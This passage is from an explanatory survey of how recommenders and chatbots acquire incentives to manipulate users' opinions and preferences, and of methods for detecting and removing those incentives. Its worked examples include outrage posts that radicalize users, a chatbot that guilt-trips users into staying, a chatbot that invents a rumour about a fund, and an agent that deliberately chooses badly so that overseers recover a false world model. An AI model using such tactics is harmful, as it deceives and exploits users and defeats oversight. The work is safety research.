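Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner takes over the users it has influenced. This worked well in the small tests but not in the recommender simulation. Farquhar and colleagues interpret the method as a restricted kind of baseline policy. Learners eventually return to users they have already influenced, so the method only weakens the incentive rather than removing it. The copies also drift apart over time.

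They then tried path-specific objectives in the same simulation, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click on what they see become more loyal, meaning more likely to come back, and everyone becomes more interested in the topics they see. The researchers treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, since there is nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. When population-based training compared the recommenders, it scored them on the interests users would have had, using one of three methods:

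- **Baseline policy:** interests as they would develop if the recommender picked topics at random.
- **Assumed drift:** each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.
- **Frozen value:** interests as they were at the start.

Over 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in interests, and the baseline policy did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, and so did the change in loyalty, as the researchers had intended. The extra computation added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first, but eventually made the recommenders more accurate and increased the drift.

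None of the methods stopped the drift. Even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation always grow fonder of whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, which strengthens the effect whether or not the system is rewarded for it. Users' interests here are not stable, so removing the incentive to change them could not protect them.

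### Side effects and the impact incentive

A small change to the calm and outrage example shows the same problem. If the outrage post gets 0.55 clicks now instead of 0.4, it scores 0.55 + 0.2 = 0.75, compared with 0.7 for the calm post. The recommender then shows the outrage post, and the user becomes extreme as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the content that most interests someone with a given view of the world may also be the content that radicalizes them. One example is enough to prove that a state is unstable, but they know of no way to prove that one is stable. They regard stability as a matter of degree, to be assessed empirically.

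Carey defined the impact incentive to cover such cases. Let W be the variable of concern, π′ a baseline policy, and δ a measure of distance. There is an incentive to impact W if every optimal policy π moves it more than some threshold c away from its baseline value:

$$E[\delta(W^{\pi}, W^{\pi'})] > c$$

The definition applies regardless of why the variable moves. If the baseline is to show calm posts, the recommender has no impact incentive on opinion when outrage earns 0.4 clicks now, because the optimal policy is the baseline. When outrage earns 0.55, the recommender has an impact incentive but still no instrumental control incentive.

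The graphical criterion is correspondingly looser. A diagram permits an impact incentive on W if and only if directed paths run from the decision to W and from the decision to a utility node. The path to utility doesn't have to pass through W. Both paths are necessary because no policy can change W if the decision can't affect it, and every policy, including the baseline, is optimal if the decision can't affect utility. They are sufficient because, when both exist, we can build a model that copies the decision to W and to utility, so any policy that gets the reward also changes W.

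A path-specific objective can't rule out an impact incentive on opinion, since posts still change opinions and earn clicks. To rule it out from the diagram alone, designers would have to stop posts from affecting opinions, or give the recommender an objective that its posts can't affect.

### Penalizing change instead

An obvious response is to charge the agent for every change it makes to the person. If W′ is the baseline value, the objective becomes

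$$U - \lambda\,\delta(W, W')$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. As Carey points out, this creates a new instrumental control incentive. Opinion now affects utility through the penalty, so the agent gains by keeping opinion close to the baseline.

Suppose that a moderate user is about to hear a persuasive talk and change their mind on some question, which will make no difference to their clicks. The calm post earns 0.7 clicks, as before. Another post, which attacks the talk, earns 0.6 and leaves the user's mind unchanged. With a penalty of 0.5, the objectives compare as follows:

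| Objective | Calm post | Post attacking the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, with opinions frozen | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Clicks, with a penalty for departing from today's opinion | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Clicks, with a penalty for departing from the opinion the user would have had without the recommender | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The second objective gives the recommender an incentive to stop people from changing their minds. Krueger and colleagues say that no incentive to change people's preferences is often better than an incentive to preserve them, because people also change for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument. The third objective allows this particular change, but it still rewards the recommender for pushing the user back towards a prediction if anything unforeseen happens to them.

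Carey thinks a path-specific objective suits designers who worry about deliberate manipulation but are happy for people to discover new interests, while a penalty suits those who know how a variable should behave and want to prevent drift from any cause. For example, if content creators are drawing users into extremism, a company may want its recommender to actively resist their influence.

### Testing a penalty on simulated users

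*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* combined three standards for judging a recommender. At each step, a simulated user picked an item from a short list, and the researchers scored it by the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. This third set stands in for natural change, because a random recommender doesn't steer anyone. The penalized objective adds the three scores with equal weight, which amounts to rewarding engagement and subtracting a penalty for departing from the two safer sets of preferences.

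The simulated users became more predictable when their preferences moved to certain regions, which gave recommenders a reason to move them there. The researchers compared myopic recommenders with long-horizon ones, which use reinforcement learning to maximize the total score over time:

| Items scored by | Myopic, engagement only | Long-horizon, engagement only | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
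|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender trained only on engagement scored highest when judged by its users' final preferences and slightly below zero when judged by their initial ones. The penalty reversed this pattern but reduced engagement by about 30%. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers trained the penalized recommender to maximize that sum.

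Because a real company can't observe preferences directly, the researchers also trained a model of users from 7,500 recorded sessions, which contained only the items on offer and the choices users made. They then trained new recommenders on users simulated by this model. The penalized recommender scored 15.52 when judged by the true preferences, and the unpenalized one scored 3.36. The learned model ranked the two correctly but rated the unpenalized one at 7.17, more than twice its true score. An auditor who relied on the model would have seen which system was worse but underestimated how bad it was.

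The penalized objective resembles a path-specific one, since it scores items by frozen and baseline preferences. But the user still picks items using their actual, changed preferences. The recommender can therefore raise its score by keeping those preferences close to the initial ones, so that the user keeps picking items they would have liked at the start. The paper warns against relying on initial preferences alone for this reason. A fully path-specific objective would also have to replace the user's actual choices with the ones they would have made if the recommender had not influenced their preferences.

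These results all come from simulations in a setting chosen so that long-horizon recommenders would manipulate users. The method also requires designers to supply a model of how preferences lead to choices.

### A counterfactual that experiments can't supply

Path-specific scores face the same difficulty as Pearl's aspirin example. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) points out that no experiment can both give a person a treatment and withhold it. Data on many people can still supply the average when there is a single step and the background variables are independent, but generally not when there are several steps.

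The obstacle is that one variable has to take two values at once. Suppose a recommender can show a video or an article on the same topic. Users who finish either one develop a firmer opinion, and they click on a follow-up only if they finished the item and hold the firmer opinion. The company treats opinion as delicate and uses the article as the default. To score the video, we need to know both whether each user would finish it, which affects clicks directly, and whether the same user would have finished the article, which determines the opinion we fill in.

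In one possible population, the same half of users would finish either item. In another, half would finish only videos and the other half only articles.

| | Same users finish both | Different users finish each |
|---|---|---|
| Users who finish the video, if shown it | 50% | 50% |
| Users who finish the article, if shown it | 50% | 50% |
| Users who click on the follow-up, after either | 50% | 50% |
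| Path-specific score of the video | 0.5 | 0 |

Every experiment gives the same results in both populations, yet the scores differ. In the second population, nobody who finishes the video would have finished the article, so no user meets both conditions for a click. Structural causal influence models usually assume that the background variables are independent, but this doesn't help because both populations can satisfy that assumption.

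Statisticians call a variable like finishing a "recanting witness". According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), the name compares the variable to a witness who makes a statement for one path and retracts it for another. The review gives a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in diagrams without hidden variables, data identify a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. In the general diagram of Farquhar and colleagues, the robust state after the first action is a recanting witness because it affects both later rewards and later delicate state.

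Any value for Z that the action can't affect removes the incentive, even a badly wrong one. But a wrong value can lead the agent to prefer the wrong action, as in the earlier choice between political and apolitical defaults.

Designers can make the score computable in several ways. In a simulation, they can run the same user twice with the same background variables. They could also hold both finishing and opinion at their default values. Finishing would then no longer have to take two values, but the recommender would get no credit for showing people something they want to finish. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out assumptions under which effects of this kind can be identified from data, one of which is that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds.

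Another approach splits the action into parts. If only a post's headline drew clicks and only its text changed opinions, a company could vary them separately. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this idea, which also fails when there is a recanting witness. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) considers experiments that can alter the information about one variable that reaches another. In the video example, an experimenter would have to make a user's opinion form as if they had not finished the video, while their clicks responded to having finished it. An experimenter can easily do this in a simulator, but not with a real person.

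*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular substitute, which fills in the missing value with a random draw from other people. For the video, this means using the opinion of a randomly chosen user who saw the article. The score is then 0.25 in both populations, which is wrong for both. In simulations of 320 settings across four scenarios, the substitute gave an effect the wrong sign in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked two paths in the wrong order in 15% to 56%.

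The substitute is exact if the outcome follows a linear model in which the two intermediate variables don't interact. It is also exact in a fully linear model where the action has the same effect on the witness for everyone with the same measured characteristics. For a recommender, the second condition would require a post to have the same effect on every user with the same profile, so a swayable user and a settled one could not share a profile.

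## When the diagram leaves out an arrow or a variable

Every proof so far starts from variables and arrows that somebody chose. If a company leaves out a variable or an arrow, draws the agent's boundary too narrowly, or treats a strategic person as passive, its proof remains valid for the diagram, but the actual recommender may gain by changing people.

### A habit that nobody drew

Suppose a company has frozen the user's opinion in its recommender's objective. As before, the calm post scores 0.7 and the outrage post 0.6. But the outrage post also gets people into the habit of checking the app, which adds 0.3 later clicks whatever their opinions. The company never thought of the habit, so its objective lets the habit vary with the post.

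| Post | Clicks now | Later clicks at the original opinion | Later clicks from the habit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Outrage | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The recommender shows outrage, and the user ends up with both the habit and the extreme opinion. The proof that there is no instrumental control incentive on opinion is still correct, because the 0.9 doesn't depend on the changed opinion, but there is an incentive on the habit, which nobody checked.

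The company's diagram can leave out a habit without being wrong, because an arrow from the post to later clicks can stand for any chain of causes between them, including one that runs through a habit. The company may have drawn the arrow to represent something harmless, such as users coming back because they liked an article. A direct arrow from a decision to a reward is therefore a reason to check which causes the modeller left out.

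If the opinion instead causes the habit, this is the earlier case of extreme users who visit more often. The incentive to influence opinion then returns, even though the company's diagram doesn't show it, unless the company also leaves out the visits that the changed opinion causes.

Some omissions don't affect the proof that an incentive is absent. For example, a user's upbringing may affect both their opinions and how much they click. Leaving it out of the diagram makes the background variables dependent, which can spoil estimates of how many clicks come from changed opinions. But the proof compares utilities for each user separately, so it holds for any mix of users. The proof can fail if the diagram omits something that the decision can affect and the reward depends on.

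The habit acts as a proxy for the opinion, as the number of followed accounts did in an earlier example. Proxies also cause problems when they are inputs to a system. In an example from Carey, a program predicts students' grades. Race influences which high school a student attends, and the school helps to predict grades. The program isn't given race, but every optimal version responds to it through the school. The program is given gender, but an optimal version can ignore it because it doesn't improve accuracy in this example. Removing the school from the program's inputs removes the incentive to respond to race.

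A company that freezes opinion, then habit, then mood can never be sure it hasn't missed another variable. Rewarding only the click on the current post is safer in this respect, because a habit that forms after a click can't have caused it. This holds even for habits nobody has thought of, but not for changes that a chatbot's reply makes to users before they rate it, because those changes can affect the rating.

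### Two diagrams that fit the same trials

Trials that vary only the post can fail to reveal a missing arrow, as the earlier example of users who could all be swayed showed. Carey gives two numerical models in which the decision D is 0 or 1 and another variable W always copies it. In one model U = W + D, and in the other U = 2D.

| Model | U if D = 0 | U if D = 1 | U if D = 1 but W is forced to 0 |
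|---|---|---|---|
| U = W + D | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| U = 2D | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If D is the post, W the opinion and U the clicks, only the first model contains an instrumental control incentive on opinion. A company that compares posts never sees the last column, however. In a second pair of models from Carey, two variables outside the agent's control always match, and the models differ only in which one causes the other. Again the data are the same under every policy. Carey and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Miller and colleagues that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions.

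Real opinions don't copy posts exactly, so the company might compare users who reacted differently to the same post. Suppose 80% of the people who see outrage become extreme and later click 0.6 times on average, while the rest stay moderate and click 0.2 times. Extreme opinions may be causing the extra clicks. Or people who enjoy arguing may be both easier to make extreme and more likely to click, in which case the opinion itself doesn't affect clicks. A company that wrongly accepts the second explanation will leave out the arrow from opinion to clicks.

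Kenton and colleagues describe a general way to find arrows: hold every other variable fixed, change one, and see whether the target responds. Here the experimenter would keep the post the same and set the opinion. Nobody can set an opinion directly, but the company could randomly invite some users to a persuasive talk outside the app. That would work only if the talk affected clicks through opinion alone. The company would also be changing people's opinions to learn whether it gains from doing so.

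The procedure finds arrows only between variables on the modeller's list, so it would not have found the habit. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that they know how to measure and set. An opinion hardly meets this standard, because it is much harder to measure and set than a post.

A modeller who is unsure whether an arrow belongs in the diagram can draw it, because omitting a real one can produce a proof that doesn't apply. An unnecessary arrow can leave the company without a proof it could otherwise have had. If everything the agent affects has an arrow to the reward, the graphical criterion can't rule out any incentive.

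### Where the agent ends

The earlier example of a learned score showed that a recommender's incentive can vanish from the diagram when the modeller treats only the part that chooses as the agent. Carey's version, which comes from Christiano, uses a Q-learner. The next state can have an instrumental control incentive if we draw the reward as the learner's utility, but it is a side effect if we draw the same learner with its own estimate of the reward as its utility. Carey warns that the learner's harmful influence on the next state may be finely tuned to its objective even where the diagram shows no incentive.

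Christiano had raised the problem privately in 2019, and Kenton and colleagues answered it with a method for finding agents by experiment. They pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how that variable depends on its parents. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the policy. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, lets the system adapt, and records which policies change.

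The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the ice changes so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start choosing left. It will also change its choice if the cheese is usually on the left instead. The experimenter can then separate goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that position was only a means. If its choice no longer affects anything, the mouse stops adapting at all, which marks the choice as a decision.

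For the calm and outrage posts, the corresponding experiment is to retrain the recommender on users whose opinions never change. Outrage posts then earn 0.6 and calm posts earn 0.7, so the new recommender shows calm posts. The switch from outrage to calm shows that the original recommender had adapted to how people's opinions respond, regardless of how its designers drew the agent in the diagram.

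Kenton and colleagues apply the method to a system with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward from those actions. When the world starts to respond differently to actions, the critic's rule changes, and the actor's rule changes only because the critic's does. The method therefore finds two agents with different goals, and a diagram that treats only one as an agent is wrong. A coarser diagram that merges them into a single agent is accurate, and it permits the incentive we would expect on the state and the reward. For the two-agent diagram, we would first have to define an incentive that captures what the actor and critic do jointly.

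The proof that this method finds the right diagram relies on five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way. For a recommender, the experimenter would have to produce users whose opinions don't depend on the posts they see. This is easy in a simulator, but whoever built the simulator has already decided how posts affect opinions.

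The method also makes mistakes that matter for manipulation. If a person and a robot share a utility, as in the assistance games meant to model a helpful robot, the method merges them into one agent, so the person is no longer someone separate whom the robot could manipulate. The method's labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out later clicks, the method can label the user's opinion as something the recommender values for its own sake.

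*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the mouse counts as an agent only when the modeller draws mechanism variables, although the models with and without them are essentially the same. The paper prefers a graded measure, based on how accurately one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal. Carey has a similar worry about which variables count as mechanisms. This is a good objection to a definition of agency, but it is weaker against the retraining experiment. If a recommender shows outrage only when outrage changes people, we should want to know that whether or not we call it an agent.

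### People who see the policy coming

Drawing a person as a chance node assumes that they react to each post or reply in a fixed way, but people also react to what they expect a system to do. Kenton and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention, following Lewis Hammond and colleagues' work on causal games. A pre-policy intervention happens before everyone settles on a way of behaving, so they can take it into account, while a post-policy intervention happens afterwards, when nobody can adapt to it.

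The difference can hide manipulation. Suppose a companion chatbot's objective is to maximize minutes of conversation. Some users say goodbye after 10 minutes, and the others stay for 15. The chatbot can answer a goodbye politely or try to make the user feel guilty, which annoys them and reduces their later use by a minute. With a polite chatbot, 60% of users say goodbye. Once users know that the chatbot will try to make them feel guilty, only 20% do.

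| Policy | Users who say goodbye | Minutes from each of them | Minutes from each of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 60% | 10 | 15 | 12.0 |
| Guilt | 20% | 9 | 15 | 13.8 |

In a diagram with the reply as the decision, the goodbye comes before the reply, so no path leads from the reply to the goodbye. There is therefore no instrumental control incentive on the user's choice to leave. Once the user has said goodbye, a polite reply also yields more than a guilt-tripping one, 10 minutes compared with 9. An analyst using this diagram would predict a polite chatbot and miss that the guilt-tripping policy yields more overall, because users who expect guilt-tripping put off leaving.

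A company could easily run the wrong test by inserting guilty replies into a few random conversations. This is a post-policy intervention, so users won't expect the replies and will leave as often as before, and the replies will seem to reduce minutes. To see the gain, the company would have to change the policy for everybody and give users time to learn about it.

Whether training would find the policy that uses guilt depends on the training method. A system that adjusts each reply based on what happens next would learn to be polite. A method that compares whole chatbots after their users have got to know them would favour the use of guilt, as might a manager who keeps whichever version has the longest conversations. Kenton and colleagues do not settle which agents learn to exploit the influence of their own policies, and two of their assumptions exclude such agents. Their method can also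 fail to detect an agent whose choices affect only somebody else's reward.

The modeller can fix the diagram by drawing the whole policy as the decision. The diagram then has a path from the policy to users' expectations, then to their choice to leave, and finally to the minutes of conversation, so the criterion no longer excludes the incentive.

Anticipation can also remove an incentive. A user who knows that a chatbot always reports success learns nothing from the report, so the chatbot gains nothing by reporting falsely. A chance node representing the user could respond to the report in any way, including ways a sensible person wouldn't. Carey therefore expects that a criterion for several agents could exclude some incentives that the single-agent criterion has to allow, and leaves that analysis to future work.

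### What a capable agent has to know

The usual alternative to a flawed diagram is an informal judgement that relies on the same assumptions without listing them. Once the company has added the habit to its diagram, anyone can question the arrow from post to habit, and the company can test it by assigning feeds at random and counting how often people open the app. Arrows that start at the agent's decision are the easiest to check because the company controls that decision, while arrows between variables within a person are much harder to check.

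Some researchers hope to get the missing structure from the agent itself. Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent that keeps choosing well when its environment changes in enough different ways must have learned a causal model of that environment. Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices alone.

An invented example shows how this can work. A doctor gains 4 points by treating a sick patient and loses 1 by treating a healthy one. In an unfamiliar ward, a share p of patients are sick, so treating a random patient gains 5p − 1 on average. We now tell the doctor that each patient has, with probability q, already received a complete cure. If the doctor switches from treating to not treating at q = 0.5, the expected gain is zero there:

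$$0.5\,(5p - 1) + 0.5\,(-1) = 0$$

This gives p = 0.4. We have learned how common the disease is by asking the doctor only whether to treat. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures of changes to recover the arrows as well as the probabilities. If the agent's choices are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may lack the weaker arrows.

The theorem covers only the causes of the agent's utility. A recommender must therefore learn about people's habits if those habits affect clicks, but it need not learn that its posts keep people awake if lost sleep doesn't affect clicks. The theorem also excludes mediated tasks, in which the decision affects utility by changing the environment. This rules out every example of manipulation discussed here, such as a post that brings in clicks by changing someone's opinion. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks.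 *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow the agent to change its environment. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps, and that succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

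$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose outrage makes a moderate user extreme 30% of the time, and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of 50 steps, the estimate of that 30% is off by at most about 10 percentage points. With goals of 500 steps, it is off by at most about 3.

In this method, the researchers give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. For example, an agent could aim for more than k of the next 20 users to become extreme after seeing outrage, or for at most k. A good agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it chooses "more than 5" when k is 5 but "at most 6" when k is 6, its choices imply that around 30% of users become extreme after seeing outrage. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

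*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The extension to partly observed environments matters here because no recommender can observe an opinion directly. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

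These results are weaker for manipulation than they may sound:

- **Permanent changes.** Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A person whom a system has changed for good can't return to their earlier state.
- **Arrows within one step.** If opinion and habit change in the same step, the recovered probabilities generally don't show which one drives the other. Carey's second pair of models has the same ambiguity.
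- **Short-sighted agents.** Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that cares only about the immediate result need not reveal anything about these probabilities. The theorem therefore offers little help with systems that designers have made myopic to prevent manipulation.

Even where a theorem applies, it shows only that we could work out a model from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues state that the agent might not use such a model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers still use the term "world model" for very different things, and that even a plain policy can be viewed as containing one implicitly. Extracting the model also requires an agent that accepts arbitrary goals, which a chatbot may do but a recommender trained only to get clicks does not. Because the method relies on the agent's choices, an agent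 that deliberately chose badly would give us a false model.

Carey has further doubts about using agents' models for safety. Real systems adapt to only some changes, so they may lack parts of the causal structure. The parts they do learn may be spread across millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or edit them. Some evidence from simple settings is encouraging. Richens and Everitt cite a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found an internal record of the board in the model, and when they edited it, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position. For a chatbot, researchers have no equally clear record of the user's opinions to compare with what the model has learned about them.

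The models that agents must learn also stop short of counterfactuals. Suppose 90% of users are extreme after an outrage post and 10% after a calm one. Two quite different populations fit these figures:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme whatever they see | 10% | 0% |
| Moderate whatever they see | 10% | 0% |
| Extreme only after outrage | 80% | 90% |
| Extreme only after calm | 0% | 10% |
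| Of those extreme after outrage, share who would otherwise be moderate | 89% | 100% |

No experiment with posts can distinguish the two populations, and distinguishing them wouldn't help a recommender get clicks. The difference matters for identifying which users the system changed, and it can matter for path-specific objectives, as in the earlier example of the video and the article. Carey sees little reason to expect agents to represent what would happen in situations that can't occur.

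That leaves the older approach of fitting a diagram to data about people. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* extends structural causal influence models so that modellers can build a large model from smaller ones, and argues that researchers can test the smaller ones separately. One example is a consumer whose spending forms a habit, so a company could in principle add a tested model of habits to its diagram of a recommender. In May 2026 the paper's authors were still developing efficient algorithms for fitting these models to data.

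## When there is no fixed human preference to protect

Alice has health problems, so she tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order her fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this case to ask which instruction the assistant should follow. A causal influence diagram with every arrow drawn correctly would not answer this. It has a node for Alice's preferences and shows how the assistant can change them, but not which of her preferences should count.

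Suppose the company trains the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues' model is a tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of "cognitive states" a person can be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and moods. T gives the probabilities of the next world state and the next cognitive state. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any event, even one that happens while the person is in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent someone's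 present dislike of a future in which they are happily manipulated.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score from natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Score from Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

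No policy is best by both sets of scores. A recommender that maximizes clicks over time in effect scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Over H steps, always showing conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and never showing them earns 10H. Always showing them earns more over three or more steps; at three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic models with two cognitive states, in which a person who leaves the first state cannot return to it. If the person would yield more reward per step after the change than they ever could without it, changing them is optimal over a long enough horizon.

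When current-reward optimization plans at the first step, it scores everything by Bob's initial preferences. This protects him only if he starts out in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and it would convert him again if he recovered. Measuring his preferences again later may not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

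The paper compares eight objectives. The table shows what each recommends for Bob, who starts in his natural state, and for Parfit's would-be poet, who longs to write poetry but would hate life as a poet.

| Who scores each step | Bob | The would-be poet |
|---|---|---|
| The person as they are at that step | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone |
| The person as they are at the end | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage him until the last step |
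| The person as they were at the start | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| The person at that step, but the system may not alter how they change | Do nothing | Leave him alone |
| The person at that step, with the system looking only one step ahead | Do nothing | Encourage him |
| A cognitive state that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
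| Every possible cognitive state, each with a veto | Do nothing | Leave him alone |

Carroll and colleagues think the poet is better left alone. Apart from the row where designers choose the judge, only two objectives leave both men alone, and both are very cautious. One forbids any change that would not have happened anyway, which would rule out tutoring. The other, which the paper calls ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. It then picks a permitted policy that no other permitted policy improves on for every version. If a student rates a course at 1 before taking it and 5 afterwards, and rates no course at 0 both times, a tutor may teach it. But a single version of the person can block a policy by rating it below inaction, and in many settings only inaction would pass.

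A system with a one-step horizon has no incentive to convert Bob, but it will serve clickbait, which gets attention now and loses the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon may learn to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues say that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon also gives the system time to benefit from converting Bob.

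They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and the scores are made up, which is enough to prove that an objective can fail but not to estimate how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### The same numbers with opposite verdicts

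Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to exercise, which would leave her energized. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even when judging what the trainer should do while she is tired.

These numbers are the same as Bob's, as are the states, actions and transitions, so an objective calculated from the model alone has to treat Bob and Diana alike. If it keeps the recommender from changing Bob's preferences, it also keeps the trainer from nudging Diana off the couch. Few people would want the recommender to change Bob's preferences, but many would want the trainer to nudge Diana, though Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this may be paternalistic.

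A better graphical criterion couldn't solve this problem, because the two cases have the same graph, functions and probabilities. Adding variables to the model might solve it. Perhaps Diana signed up for a trainer because she knew she would resist it, whereas Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that leaving out such facts is part of the reason the cases look identical. But they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant facts for something like a social media feed, which can influence people's hobbies, travel and politics at once.

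One candidate for an extra variable is people's meta-preferences, or what they want their preferences to be. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and argue that people's preferences about how they change matter to the distinction. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* argues that a recommender that learned users' meta-preferences could serve them better while respecting their autonomy. A platform could ask users directly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and, after a change, whether they approve of it.

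The answers depend on when the platform asks. Just before the change, Bob and Diana would both refuse it, and afterwards both would approve. To tell them apart, the platform would need to have asked at some other time, such as the day Diana signed up. A system can also influence meta-preferences, since a feed that makes someone extreme may make them glad to be extreme. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, compare this to the observer effect, in which measuring something changes it. A learning system often changes the preferences it learns, so a company can't treat its users' clicks, or their later approval, as independent evidence of what they wanted.

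### Teaching and misleading along one path

Good and bad influence can also share a path within a single model. Suppose a chatbot earns a reward whenever a user moves their savings out of a fund with high fees. It can explain the fees, invent a rumour that the fund is about to collapse, or make small talk. The explanation and the rumour both work by lowering the user's opinion of the fund. With invented figures:

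| Reply | Users who move their savings | Score with the opinion held as after small talk |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 10% | 10% |
| Explanation of the fees | 60% | 10% |
| False rumour | 80% | 10% |

A path-specific objective that treats the user's opinion as delicate removes the chatbot's reasons both to lie and to explain. If the company also slightly penalized long replies, the chatbot would make small talk instead. The test for an instrumental control incentive can't distinguish lying from explaining either, because it depends only on what would happen if the user's opinion were different, not on how the user formed it.

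The designers could split the opinion into a belief about fees and a belief about collapse, then freeze only the second. This works for the lies they think of in advance but doesn't cover true statements that mislead. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of telling someone about real, recent plane crashes to keep them from flying.

Some systems exist to influence people. The same paper mentions software that learns the best order for maths exercises. Such a system has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without changing those beliefs.

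Teaching differs from misleading largely in how it changes a belief. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as offering facts and reasons that a person can examine, and manipulation as influence that bypasses their ability to reason. On this view, the process of manipulation always does some harm, even if the result does not harm the person. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Cutting the path removes the incentive to do either on purpose, but someone who relies on the savings chatbot for financial information may still never hear about the fees.

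### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Causal influence diagrams deal most directly with incentive, and the researchers recommend them for analysing it. But the diagrams can miss manipulative behaviour that a language model picks up by imitating text from the internet, because the model's objective gives it no incentive to change anybody. An analyst has to look at the training data to find the source of that behaviour.

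Assessing intent requires either a diagram of the agent's own model of the world or the behavioural tests described earlier. Carroll, Chan and colleagues want a notion like intent to distinguish a system that does something manipulative once, while trying actions at random, from one that does it systematically.

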